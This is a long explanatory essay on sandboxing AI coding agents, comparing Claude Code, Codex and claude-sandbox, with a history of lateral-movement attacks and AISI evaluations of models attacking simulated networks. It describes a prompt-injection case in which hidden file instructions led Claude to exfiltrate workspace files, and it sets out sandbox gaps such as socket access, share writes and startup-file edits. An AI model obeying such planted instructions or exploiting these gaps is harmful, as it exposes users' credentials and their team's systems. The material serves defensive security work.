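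Whoever controls a domain chooses the address it resolves to, so an allowed outside hostname could point to 127.0.0.1. Claude Code's proxy looks up each allowed name and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to loopback, link-local or the workstation's own addresses. The name `localhost` is exempt. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address it found.

An allowed intranet name can still connect because that list doesn't include private addresses. The proxy runs on Alice's workstation, which is on the company network, so it can reach 10.0.0.5 just as her browser can. If she allows `*.corp.example` to avoid some prompts, the agent can reach every internal machine under that domain.

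Codex is stricter. It blocks connections to a hostname that resolves to a private IP address, even if the user has allowed that hostname. To permit the connection, the user has to list the exact address, not a wildcard, or turn on a broader setting. This suits a company that wants to stop an agent from moving between its machines, but developers have to look up addresses that may change.

OpenAI describes its check as best-effort, because a domain's owner can change the domain's address between the check and the connection. It advises adding controls lower in the network if hostile name servers are a concern. Claude Code's check doesn't apply to connections that go through a company's upstream proxy, or to a command that requests a numeric address. In `bypassPermissions` mode without `strictAllowlist`, a command on a cloud machine could therefore request the metadata address directly.

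The development container tool claude-sandbox takes nearly the opposite approach. According to its *Deliberately exposed and out of scope*, it blocks private and link-local address ranges to stop a compromised session from reaching internal hosts, but leaves the internet open.

| Destination | Claude Code | Codex with its proxy on | claude-sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed name leading to the metadata address | Refused | Refused | Blocked |
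| Allowed name leading to 10.0.0.5 | Connects | Refused unless the user lists the address | Blocked unless the user lists the address |
| Unlisted internet host | Depends on the permission mode | Refused or needs approval | Connects |

With claude-sandbox, Alice's agent couldn't reach the build server at its private address. But the tool leaves GitHub and GitLab tokens readable so the agent can push code, and a hostile command could send those tokens anywhere on the internet. claude-sandbox recommends adding Claude Code's allowlist if that is a concern.

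Access to `localhost` depends on the operating system. On Linux, each sandboxed command has its own private `localhost`, so a test can reach a server it started but not the database Alice runs on her workstation. On macOS, the setting that lets commands connect to local servers gives them access to every port on `localhost`. Anthropic warns that a command could then use a debugger listening there without a password to act outside the sandbox.

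### Local sockets

Programs on the same computer often exchange messages through a Unix socket, which usually appears as a special file. Cutting off the network doesn't block the socket, because its messages don't use the network. Making the folder read-only doesn't block it either, because connecting doesn't change any file on the disk. The program at the other end runs outside the sandbox with its own permissions, so it can do things for a sandboxed command that the command can't do itself.

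The Docker socket is the most serious case. Anthropic says that letting commands use `/var/run/docker.sock` effectively gives them access to the host, as does mounting the socket in a container. This access includes the host's ordinary network access.

Users can create much the same problem without allowing the socket. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so a user may exempt `docker compose` commands from it. These commands take their instructions from a project file that the agent can edit, so the agent could write the instructions and then run them outside the sandbox.

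The SSH agent, the program that holds Alice's unlocked SSH key, also takes requests through a socket. If a command can reach that socket, it can use the key even when `~/.ssh` is hidden, and only the limit on connections keeps it from reaching the build server.

Codex's network proxy blocks Unix sockets unless the user lists them. Claude Code needs its optional seccomp filter to block them on Linux. Landlock recently gained an access right that covers connections to Unix sockets, according to Salaün, but older kernels don't have it. On macOS, Apple Events let one application control another. Claude Code blocks them by default because a command could use them to start programs outside the sandbox.

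### Why a mounted share stays reachable

The team share needs its own file rule because a command whose network connections are blocked can normally still reach the share. The Linux kernel documentation describes the SMB client as a module of the virtual file system, the part of the kernel that directs each file operation to the right disk or share. The module has its own network buffers and sends its own requests to the server. NFS works similarly, through a kernel module called `nfs.ko`, according to the documentation's *NFS Client*.

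Suppose a sandboxed command has no network access but may write to `/mnt/team`:

1. The command asks the kernel to open `build.sh` and change a line, using the same calls as for a local file.
2. The kernel recognises that the file is on an NFS mount and passes the request to its NFS client.
3. The NFS client sends the change to the file server over its own connection.
4. The server saves the file, and the command sees that its write succeeded.

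A command that accesses files on a mounted network share doesn't open a network connection itself, so a seccomp filter on network calls won't block the access. Moving the command into a separate network namespace doesn't help either, because the share keeps using the network of the workstation that mounted it. Landlock's network rules have the same limit. According to a documentation change proposed on the Linux-security-module mailing list, they apply to sockets created by the sandboxed process and don't restrict sockets created earlier.

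Alice can test this by allowing no hosts and asking Claude to run a command that lists `/mnt/team`. Claude Code's default file rules should let the command read the share but not change it. The file rule protects the build script. Landlock's file rules work the same way, since Salaün advises users to choose which folders to allow regardless of the underlying filesystem.

A writable share can also let data out. An agent with no internet access could copy a password there for someone else to collect.

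To keep the agent away from the team's files, Alice has to both hide the mounted folder and block connections to the file server. If she only hides the folder, a command could still run its own SMB or NFS program and connect to the server directly, using a stored password if the server asks for one.

### What an allowed host makes possible

An allowlist limits which servers an agent can contact, but not what its requests do there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine whose allowlist has to include Anthropic's own API. Anthropic received a report of an attack that used this entry, in which a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because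 the destination was on the list.

Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning it permits everything a command can do at that host. To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy that reads requests to its API and passes only those carrying the virtual machine's own session token, so the attacker's key no longer works there.

A proxy must decrypt a request to check whose key it carries. Claude Code's proxy normally doesn't decrypt HTTPS, so it relies on the hostname the command gives it. Anthropic warns that a hostile program may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one behind the same web service. Allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` is risky even without this trick, because anyone can have an account there.

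### Denying and masking credentials

A `deny` rule is one of two ways Claude Code can keep credentials from sandboxed commands. It blocks a credential file or removes an environment variable before the command starts. This is the safer choice for credentials the task doesn't need, but it prevents tools that have to log in from working.

A `mask` rule gives the command a placeholder instead. This suits files such as `~/.npmrc` that mix settings with secrets. Suppose Alice uses a private package registry and masks only the password, or token, in that file:

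1. On Linux, Claude Code shows sandboxed commands a copy of the file with the registry's real address but a placeholder for the token.
2. `npm` reads the copy and sends a request containing the placeholder.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to the registry over a new encrypted connection.
4. The registry accepts the token, and `npm` installs the package without ever having the real value.

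A malicious package that reads the file gets only the placeholder, which doesn't work anywhere else. On macOS, masking a file blocks all access to it, so `npm` couldn't use it to log in. Masking an environment variable doesn't have this limit.

The proxy has to decrypt the request because HTTPS encrypts the part that contains the token. Alice has to turn on an experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, and her tools have to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the registry's. Without decryption, the registry receives the placeholder and rejects the login, but the token stays secret. Codex's proxy can also decrypt traffic for inspection, though the sample configuration in its README, *network proxy*, has this turned off.

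Requests to Amazon's cloud services carry a signature calculated from the request and the secret key, so swapping in the real key afterwards would leave the signature wrong. Claude Code's proxy therefore signs the request again, but it can't do this for some kinds of request, such as streaming uploads.

Alice should list the registry as the only host that may receive the token, because otherwise the proxy will insert it in requests to every allowed host. She should also choose `deny` for cases where her pattern doesn't match the token, so that Claude Code hides the real file. By default, it skips the rule and leaves the file readable.

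Masking stops a hostile command from stealing a credential but not from using it. If the registry token allows publishing, the command could publish a package through the proxy while the session lasts. For Git, Claude Code's web version limits misuse as well as theft. Anthropic gives the session a limited credential, and a proxy checks details such as the branch before adding the real GitHub token.

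OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a similar arrangement, in which an outside broker adds credentials to approved requests. It warns that the agent's code can still read a secret fetched from a secure store and placed in the agent's environment.

SSH keys don't suit masking, because a login uses the key to sign a message and never sends the key. To use Git over SSH inside the sandbox, Alice has to give commands access to either the key file or the SSH agent's socket. She can avoid both by using Git over HTTPS with a masked token.

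### OpenAI's own network policy

*Running Codex safely* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's rules for its own developers, which are looser than Codex's offline default but still restrict where commands can connect.

| Part of the policy | OpenAI's setting |
|---|---|
| Allowed without asking | `*.openai.com` and Microsoft's login service |
| Always refused | `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text |
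| Other hosts | Need approval |
| Local connections | Allowed |
| Web search | OpenAI's stored copies of pages only |
| Codex and MCP login credentials | Stored in the operating system's keyring |

Refusing `pastebin.com` matters even with an allowlist, because otherwise a person or another agent could approve access to it. OpenAI, for example, sends requests to cross the sandbox boundary to a second agent, which can approve low-risk ones itself.

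Some settings are more permissive than they look. A comment in the configuration says local connections are on so Codex can use `localhost`, but OpenAI's documentation says the same setting also permits wider access to private addresses. The entry for `*.openai.com` covers OpenAI's API, but the published settings don't check whose key a request carries. The Cowork attack shows why requests to a vendor's own API need that check.

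OpenAI also lets certain commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including `kubectl get`, which reads information from Kubernetes. OpenAI allows it for debugging, but it can also return stored passwords if the developer's account has access to them. A company copying this rule should first limit what that account can read.

### Does either restriction work alone?

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send SSH keys off the machine, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system to regain network access. On Alice's workstation, each combination of these limits leaves different routes open for a compromise to spread.

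| Limits on commands | Build server | Build script on the team share | Secrets outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes confined, network open | Can read the key and log in | Read-only | Can be sent anywhere |
| Network limited, files open | Planted code can log in later | Writable | Can be copied to the share |
| Writes confined, network limited | No login unless Alice allows the server | Read-only | Readable, and can be sent to allowed hosts |
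| Writes confined, reads blocked, network limited | No connection or key | No access | Hidden if the rules cover them |

Restricting what a coding agent can read makes an open network less dangerous, but not safe. If Alice hides her SSH key and blocks the SSH agent's socket, the coding agent's commands can no longer log in to the build server as her. But they could still use internal services that need no password and send out anything in the project, including a forgotten `.env` file.

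The second half holds even without the escape that Anthropic describes. An agent with open file access could add a line to Alice's `.bashrc` that would run with her full network access the next time she opened a terminal. On the team share, it can add a line to `build.sh` without needing to regain network access, because Bob's laptop and the build server will run that line.

Claude Code offers this combination through `sandbox.filesystem.disabled`, a setting for people who want to control only where commands connect. Anthropic warns that commands could then change startup files to widen their own access. For Alice, the setting would also make the share, the USB stick and the second disk writable again.

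Neither layer covers local MCP servers, hooks or WebFetch. To limit their connections, Alice would have to run the whole Claude Code process inside Anthropic's sandbox package, a container or a virtual machine, with a network allowlist.

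## How attacks have spread between accounts, shares and drives

The argument for putting the strictest limits on connections and credentials assumes that attackers usually reach other machines by logging in to them. Earlier attacks provide a rough check of this assumption. Some spread through logins, but others spread through shared folders or USB sticks, where a network allowlist may not help. None of the attacks below involved a coding agent, so they are evidence about which routes attacks can take, but not about how often agents use those routes.

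### The 1988 Internet worm

On 2 November 1988, someone released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on the early Internet. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) analysed reconstructions of its code. The Internet then had about 60,000 computers, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991). The worm reached thousands of them, although it could run on only two types. It damaged no files, but it kept reinfecting machines until they were running too many copies and failed.

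The worm broke into some machines through flaws in two network programs and others through people's accounts. At the time, Unix kept scrambled passwords in a file that every user could read, so the worm could test guesses without trying to log in. Some sites reported that this quickly revealed over half of their passwords. Once it had a person's password, the worm read files in home directories to find other machines where that person had an account, and tried the password there.

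The worm also used trusted logins, which let certain users on certain other machines log in without a password. Trust often went both ways, so the machines that an infected machine trusted would probably accept logins from the worm too.

Restricting where the worm could write files would hardly have slowed it. Spafford found that it wrote to disk only when copying itself to a new machine, and it left those files in a temporary directory, a kind of location that Codex and Claude Code both leave writable. A network allowlist would have blocked its connections. A read block would have hidden the lists in home directories, but some lists of trusted machines were in `/etc`, which Claude Code's block leaves readable.

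Unix systems have since moved the scrambled passwords to a file that only root can read, as Spafford recommended. He also wanted to replace permanent trust between machines with keys that expire. SSH replaced the old remote login tools, but an ordinary SSH key still works until someone removes it from the server. If Alice's key has no passphrase, a program that can read it can log in to any server that accepts it, much as the worm used trusted logins.

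### How far a list of past logins leads

An attacker with a stolen SSH key has to find the machines that accept it. Each account's `known_hosts` file makes this easier because it lists the servers the user has connected to. SSH uses this list to detect if a server is later replaced by an impostor.

In 2004, one attacker used these files while breaking into universities, companies, national laboratories and military sites. *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting* (Schechter, Jung and colleagues, 2006) reports that one site's logs showed connections to the listed machines immediately after the attacker read the file.

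To measure how far an attacker could spread using such lists, the researchers collected data from 2,477 accounts on 173 machines. The lists contained 12,035 different addresses. Starting from each machine, they followed its lists to other machines, then the lists on those. From the median machine, an attacker could reach more than a hundred others in two steps and about 2,000 in three.

That calculation assumes the attacker can break into every listed server through a software flaw. An attacker relying on stolen keys would get into fewer. But the researchers could follow the lists only on machines that had taken part, so the real chains could be longer than the ones they traced.

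The study also found 447 private key files, 276 of which (61.7%) had no passphrase. Accounts with an unprotected key listed 4,314 (36%) of the addresses.

The 5% of users with the most far-reaching lists had connected to over 75% of all the addresses. Four machines each had more than 100 users and over 1,000 destinations, probably because people logged in to them and then continued to other servers. An attacker who controls such a machine can steal or use the credentials of everyone who passes through it. For a team using coding agents, this suggests hiding keys first on shared login machines and on the computers of administrators, whose keys open many servers.

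The sample is limited because people chose to take part, 73 of the 173 machines had `.edu` addresses, and 63 machines supplied 2,359 of the accounts. The data is also about twenty years old, so the 61.7% may not hold today. The data does show that many users left keys unprotected when SSH made that convenient.

OpenSSH responded in March 2005 with an option to store the server names in scrambled form. This made the list harder for attackers to use, but Schechter and colleagues point out that an attacker could still identify machines on the same small network with fewer than 256 guesses per entry. A developer adds in *known_hosts vulnerability?*, a discussion on an OpenSSH mailing list, that the same names appear in shell histories and lists of current connections.

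On Alice's workstation, blocking `~/.ssh` would hide her key and her `known_hosts` file, but not the commands in her shell history. Blocking her whole home directory would hide all three. The same developer notes that an attacker inside an account can more easily make the account run a fake `ssh` program that records passwords. Confining writes to the workspace helps against this, because the attacker would normally have to change something outside it.

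### The 2020 supercomputer intrusions

In May 2020, attackers broke into research computers across Europe. In *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE counted nearly a dozen affected supercomputers and data centres. SecurityWeek names victims at Jülich, Dresden and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany, and ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

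Researchers often have accounts at several centres and use SSH keys to move between them without typing passwords. The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials" (quoted in Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks*).

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) is a first-hand account from the University of Bath, where Davenport led the response. Bath's supercomputer, Balena, had about 400 users. Davenport's team believed the attackers had come from other centres where some of those users also had accounts. The attack had probably entered Britain through ARCHER, and there was strong evidence that it had been in Germany before that. Balena was offline from 13 to 22 May.

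At another British centre, the intruder also gained root access, so file permissions no longer protected other researchers' keys. Six years later, Davenport said the flaw that allowed this was still not publicly known. Investigators also do not fully understand how the attackers stole the SSH credentials. EGI's team said some victims, but not all, had found altered SSH programs.

The defenders first restricted connections and credentials. Bath stopped outgoing access from Balena on 12 May, the day before the team concluded that Balena itself was compromised. Staff at another centre suggested disabling all SSH keys because the attack was probably spreading through them, and Edinburgh replaced every password and key on ARCHER. Bath also made users who had been active during the attack change their university passwords, in case the attackers had recorded them.

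Davenport raises a problem that also applies to Alice's build server. The server's administrator can see her public key but can't tell whether her private key has a passphrase or which computers hold copies of it. The administrator therefore can't know that her coding agent can read the private key. Either Alice has to restrict the agent's access on her own workstation, or the administrator has to require something besides the key.

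The attackers' purpose is disputed, and there may have been more than one group. Duo describes one set of attacks that installed cryptocurrency-mining software and another that only left a way back in. Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) quotes the University of Edinburgh as saying that reports linking its incident to mining were incorrect. EGI describes the hopping in relation to the mining group, but Bath reached a similar conclusion about its own case.

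The breaches also strengthened the case for separating users of the same machine. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) cites them as the most serious example of why research computers need better security. Separation would limit an intruder who has only one ordinary account, but it offers much less protection against someone with root.

### NotPetya and Windows file sharing

NotPetya, a destructive program, also spread through file sharing, but differently from the changed build script on Alice's team share. In June 2017, attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and companies installed the update as part of normal maintenance. The attack therefore began with trusted software, as an attack does when a coding agent installs a malicious package.

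Once inside a company's network, NotPetya collected login details from the memory of infected Windows computers. It used them to copy itself to other computers through administrative shares, which Windows provides for remote management, and then ran the copies. It also spread by exploiting two flaws in Windows file sharing (SMB) that Microsoft had fixed in March 2017. Fully updated computers could still be infected, because they would accept a valid administrator's login.

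The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

Making mounted folders read-only would have done little against this route, because NotPetya opened its own SMB connections. Blocking SMB between workstations or using different administrator credentials on different machines would have slowed it. A sandbox's network limits would similarly slow a command that tried to spread this way. The command would also normally lack the administrator rights needed to collect other people's logins from memory.

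Alice's access to the team share is weaker than the access NotPetya used, because she can change files there but can't make the file server start a program. An attacker who alters `build.sh` has to wait until Bob or the nightly job runs it.

### Ransomware that encrypts files on other machines

Ransomware encrypts files, making them unreadable, so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. In remote encryption, the ransomware runs on one computer but encrypts files on others through their shared folders. It opens a file, encrypts the contents and saves the result back to the share. The ransomware doesn't run on the file server, so security software there can detect only file changes made by an account that is allowed to make them.

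A compromised agent could do much the same to `/mnt/team` with only Alice's existing write access. The damage would reach the whole team without anyone having to run anything afterwards.

In human-operated ransomware attacks, people direct the intrusion instead of releasing a program to spread by itself. Microsoft reported in 2023 that, on average, 60% of these attacks used remote encryption. In its 2024 figures, over 90% of the attacks that reached the ransom stage involved unmanaged devices (computers outside the control of the organisation's IT department), which the attackers used either to get in or to encrypt files remotely. The 2024 figure combines these two uses, so it doesn't update the 60%.

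Both numbers come from organisations whose systems Microsoft can observe. Microsoft's automatic defences may also bias the 2024 figure. The company says they helped cut the number of attacks that reached encryption to a third over two years. If those defences mainly stop attacks on managed computers, a larger share of the remaining attacks will involve unmanaged ones, even if attackers haven't changed their methods.

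Limiting where a coding agent can write is the most important restriction here, because blocking the network doesn't cut off a mounted share. Write limits would also protect the old backups on `/data`, which an attacker would want to destroy so the team couldn't restore its files.

But one developer's sandbox does little to protect a share that other people can reach from unmanaged devices. If Alice confines her agent but Bob connects an old laptop with no protection, an attacker can encrypt the shared files from Bob's laptop. The team also needs backups that ordinary accounts can't change.

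### Conficker and removable drives

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, first spread through a flaw in a Windows network service. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many computers didn't have it. A version from the end of that year could also guess weak passwords for shared folders and copy itself to removable drives. It added a file to each drive so that AutoRun would start the worm, or offer to start it, when the drive was plugged into another computer.

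Conficker infected millions of computers. The exact number is uncertain because researchers often counted Internet addresses, and computers can share an address or use several over time.

Conficker's spread through USB drives let it reach computers that a firewall protected from the original flaw, and some that had no network connection. Network limits on the first computer wouldn't have stopped it from writing to the drive. 
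Blocking those writes would have prevented this spread, as would blocking programs from starting automatically on the next computer.

Microsoft adopted the second kind of rule. Windows 7, released in 2009, no longer let AutoRun start programs from USB sticks, though AutoRun still worked for CDs and DVDs. Microsoft offered the same change for Windows XP and Vista as an optional download, then began distributing it through Windows Update in February 2011.

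Microsoft measured the result with its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which checks Windows computers for common malware each month. Microsoft reported that by May 2011, infections per scanned computer from malware that abused AutoRun had fallen by 59% on Windows XP and 74% on Vista, compared with 2010.

#### Does the AutoRun change work as a natural experiment?

Microsoft's change has some features of a natural experiment, in which researchers treat a change they didn't arrange as a test. Microsoft altered one behaviour on a very large number of computers within a few months and used the same tool before and after. Windows 7 already had the new behaviour, so it provides a comparison group.

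Even so, several things could have affected the result:

- **Other protection.** Computers that received the AutoRun change through Windows Update also received security fixes, which could have prevented some infections.
- **Missing computers.** The tool reports only on computers that run it, so the figures leave out many badly maintained machines, where infections were probably more common.
- **Other routes.** The malware in the count could often spread in other ways too, as Conficker did. The fall therefore doesn't show what share of infections had come from USB sticks.
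- **Effects on other computers.** Each infection prevented also meant fewer infected sticks. Computers without the change would have benefited, which makes a comparison between the two groups understate the effect.

An existing downward trend would also make the change look more effective than it was. Still, given the size and timing of the fall, the AutoRun change likely caused a good part of it. This is better evidence than most security measures have, because it compares actual infections before and after the change.

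The AutoRun figures support write confinement only indirectly. Microsoft stopped a file from running automatically on the receiving computer, while write confinement stops the first computer from planting the file. Both break one step in the spread and still let people share files. The figures make it more plausible that breaking one step can greatly reduce infections, even when the malware has other ways to spread.

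The history is also a reason to change the default. The optional download had been available since 2009, but the fall that Microsoft reported came after distribution through Windows Update. Claude Code's sandbox may have the same problem as the optional download, because users have to turn it on.

In Alice's team, the nightly job on the build server is the closest equivalent to AutoRun, because it runs `build.sh` without anyone looking at the file first. The team could make the job run only a reviewed version of the script, which would protect the build server from scripts altered on any computer, including those with no sandbox.

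### What recent incident reports add

The older cases show which routes are possible, but many of their details depend on old software. The latest edition of Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026.

Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that phishing, in which attackers trick people with deceptive messages, was the way in for 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, up from 7% a year earlier. Attacks on flaws in applications exposed to the Internet rose from 15% to 24%.

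The figures on valid accounts are more relevant to lateral movement. In 52.2% of the intrusions that began with a valid account, the attackers went on to collect more credentials. Another 18.4% involved password spraying, in which attackers try common passwords on many accounts. The 1988 worm exploited a similar weakness.

InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) reports that Microsoft's responders repeatedly saw attackers take over a person's account, find credentials meant for programs, such as API keys, and use them to gain further access. A coding agent's commands already run as Alice, so they start in a similar position to an attacker who has taken over her account. Hiding credential files would make it harder to find credentials and use them to gain further access.

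These percentages don't measure how often attackers reached other machines through a remote login or a shared folder. The 52.2% applies only to intrusions that began with a valid account, and collecting a credential doesn't prove that the attacker used it on another machine. The figures therefore support protecting credentials, but they don't show whether that matters more than protecting shares.

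Microsoft's sample isn't typical of all computers either. It covers organisations that noticed an intrusion and called in Microsoft's responders, and these probably use Microsoft's accounts and cloud services more than most. A small team with Linux workstations and an NFS share would rarely appear in the data. Microsoft also sells identity and security products, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the problems they address, though that doesn't make the counts wrong.

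The share of incidents starting with phishing rose from 7% to 23%, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026) reports that the share starting with other kinds of social engineering fell from 15% to 7% over the same period. Together, the two categories rose from 22% to 30%, a much smaller change than the phishing figure alone suggests.

### Which lessons apply to coding agents

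A sandbox on Alice's workstation helps only against attacks that start in a command her agent runs. It wouldn't have helped against an attacker who phished Bob or logged in to the file server directly. The table shows what each restriction would do if a command in her agent's session took the same route.

| Route | Write confinement | Read block | Network limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed passwords and trusted logins (1988 worm) | Little effect | Hides lists of other machines in home directories | Block the logins |
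| Stolen SSH keys (2020 intrusions) | Doesn't stop a login | Hides the key files | Block logins to servers Alice hasn't allowed |
| Copying a program over new SMB connections (NotPetya) | Little effect | Little effect | Block the connections |
| Encrypting files on a mounted share | Blocks it | Blocks it if the rules cover the share | No effect |
| Copying a program to a USB stick (Conficker) | Blocks it on Linux and macOS | Blocks it if the rules cover the drive | No effect |

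A separate machine with only the project attached has no share or USB stick to write to, but it still needs network limits to block the first three routes.

The last row has an exception on Windows, where Conficker spread, because Codex's sandbox there probably can't protect a USB stick in FAT or exFAT format. Write confinement therefore seems weakest on the platform where malware on removable drives has done the most harm. Since Windows no longer starts programs from USB sticks automatically, someone would usually have to open the planted file.

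The 1988 worm looked for other machines in places its author had chosen in advance, but a coding agent can read a setup guide or deployment script and work out which server matters and how the team logs in. Hiding the standard list of SSH hosts may therefore achieve less against a manipulated agent than against a worm.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft found that AI had cut the time attackers need to find credentials and move to other machines from days to minutes, though the methods weren't new. At Bath, the team had most of a day between the first warning and its decision to stop outgoing access. A team that plans to cut an agent's connections after noticing unusual behaviour may not have that long, so it has to restrict the agent's access before the session starts.

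There is less evidence for the route through Alice's build script than for the others. MITRE lists tainted shared content as a known technique, but the ransomware figures cover encrypted files, not altered scripts that a colleague later runs. None of these figures include accidents, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a dataset.

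## Spread through developers' machines and coding agents

Attacks and accidents from 2025 and 2026 resemble Alice's situation more closely than the older worms and ransomware do. Malicious packages have stolen credentials from developers' computers and used them to spread, and AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems during security tests.

### The Nx compromise

On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects that had 4.6 million weekly downloads on npm (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). The altered versions stayed available for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025, *s1ngularity*).

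To publish the malicious Nx packages, the attackers needed one of the project's npm tokens. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package* traces the token's theft to a five-day-old flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflow. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* treats the token theft as a working theory.

When a developer installed an altered version, a script ran automatically and searched for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10894*, the script posted what it found to a GitHub repository under the developer's own account. These repositories were public, so anyone could copy the contents.

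The script also checked for command-line AI tools, such as Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q, and tried to use them in the search. An ordinary script finds only the kinds of file its author thought of, but an agent can work from a description and recognise a password in an unusual place. Gooding and colleagues call the attack one of the first documented cases of attackers using AI tools this way.

Here the package started the agent, so a sandbox around the agent's commands would not have contained the package. If Alice had installed Nx in her own terminal, the script would have run with all her permissions. It could have read her key files itself or started her agent with any settings. If her agent had run the installation inside a sandbox, a read block would have hidden most of what the script searched for. A separate machine that held only the project would have done the same.

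Restricting file writes would not have prevented the theft. A network allowlist would have prevented the upload only if it excluded GitHub, which many developers have to allow.

BeyondMachines reports that the cloud security company Wiz found over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files in the public repositories. On 28 and 29 August, someone used leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public. *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack* quotes researchers who thought a single automated process had made the changes. Wiz counted over 190 affected users or organisations and over 3,000 repositories in this second wave, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Nx Packages in s1ngularity* (2025). Wiz could not tell whether the same attacker was responsible, because the first attack had left the tokens where anyone could get them.

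The second wave needed no access to the developers' computers, so by then no sandbox could help. The only remedy was to cancel the tokens.

### Shai-Hulud

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025, stole credentials and used them to infect more packages. That month, the American cybersecurity agency CISA reported in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) that over 500 packages had been compromised.

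The worm searched each infected computer for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. It sent these to the attacker and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) describes how the worm then spread by logging in to npm as the compromised developer and adding its code to that person's packages. Everyone who installed one of those packages also ran the worm.

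Different restrictions apply to the theft and the spread:

| Step | What the worm needs | What would block it on a developer's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Find credentials | Read access to the files or environment variables that hold them | A read block that covers the files, with the variables removed, or a separate machine without the credentials |
| Send them out | A connection to GitHub or the attacker's server | A network allowlist that includes neither |
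| Publish infected packages | A connection to npm and a token that can publish | Keeping the token away from the agent's commands |

A network allowlist can't easily block the last row, because npm accepts new packages at the same address from which it serves downloads. An allowlist that lets Alice's agent install packages therefore also lets a hostile command publish them. Masking the token wouldn't prevent that either. But installing public packages requires no login, so if Alice maintains a package, she can keep the publishing token out of the agent's reach and publish from a terminal herself after reading the changes.

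A malicious package published to a registry spreads like the altered `build.sh` on the team share, but on a larger scale, because other people run both files trusting where they came from. Write confinement on Alice's workstation protects Bob from the altered script, but it has no effect on a change published to npm, which goes out over the network under her name.

A second wave followed in November. *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (WASOC, 2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security team, describes a destructive variant that used maintainers' accounts to publish altered versions of legitimate packages. *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack* (Berrueta, 2026) reports that Microsoft saw its associated files between 24 November and 1 December. The attack came shortly before npm was due to cancel older tokens.

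BeyondMachines' *Massive npm supply chain attack dubbed Shai Hulud 2 actively exploiting packages* lists packages from Zapier, PostHog and Postman, and hundreds of supporting libraries, as affected. The "hundreds" figure is second-hand and CISA's count of 500 covers only September, so the two figures don't show whether the second wave was larger. MITRE lists a further program, Mini Shai-Hulud, among those that have taken keys from `~/.ssh`.

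These attacks did not require an AI agent, and a developer who installs packages by hand faces the same risk. An agent mainly adds to that risk by installing more packages with less oversight. The attacks show that reading credentials on one developer's computer can be enough to reach many others, so leaving file reads unrestricted during an installation is a serious problem.

### A simulated attack on a company network

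Finding a credential is only the first part of lateral movement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can do the rest using "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers in four separate segments. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps include stealing credentials and moving between computers.

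Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time.

| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
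| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the first GPT-5.5 figure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the later one and the newer Mythos result. With ten attempts each, even the difference between three and six completions could easily be chance. The change from no completions by any earlier model to several by two models is more convincing.

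Models that anyone can download are some months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. A full-length run cost an estimated $46. An attacker who runs such a model privately doesn't have to get past a vendor's monitoring.

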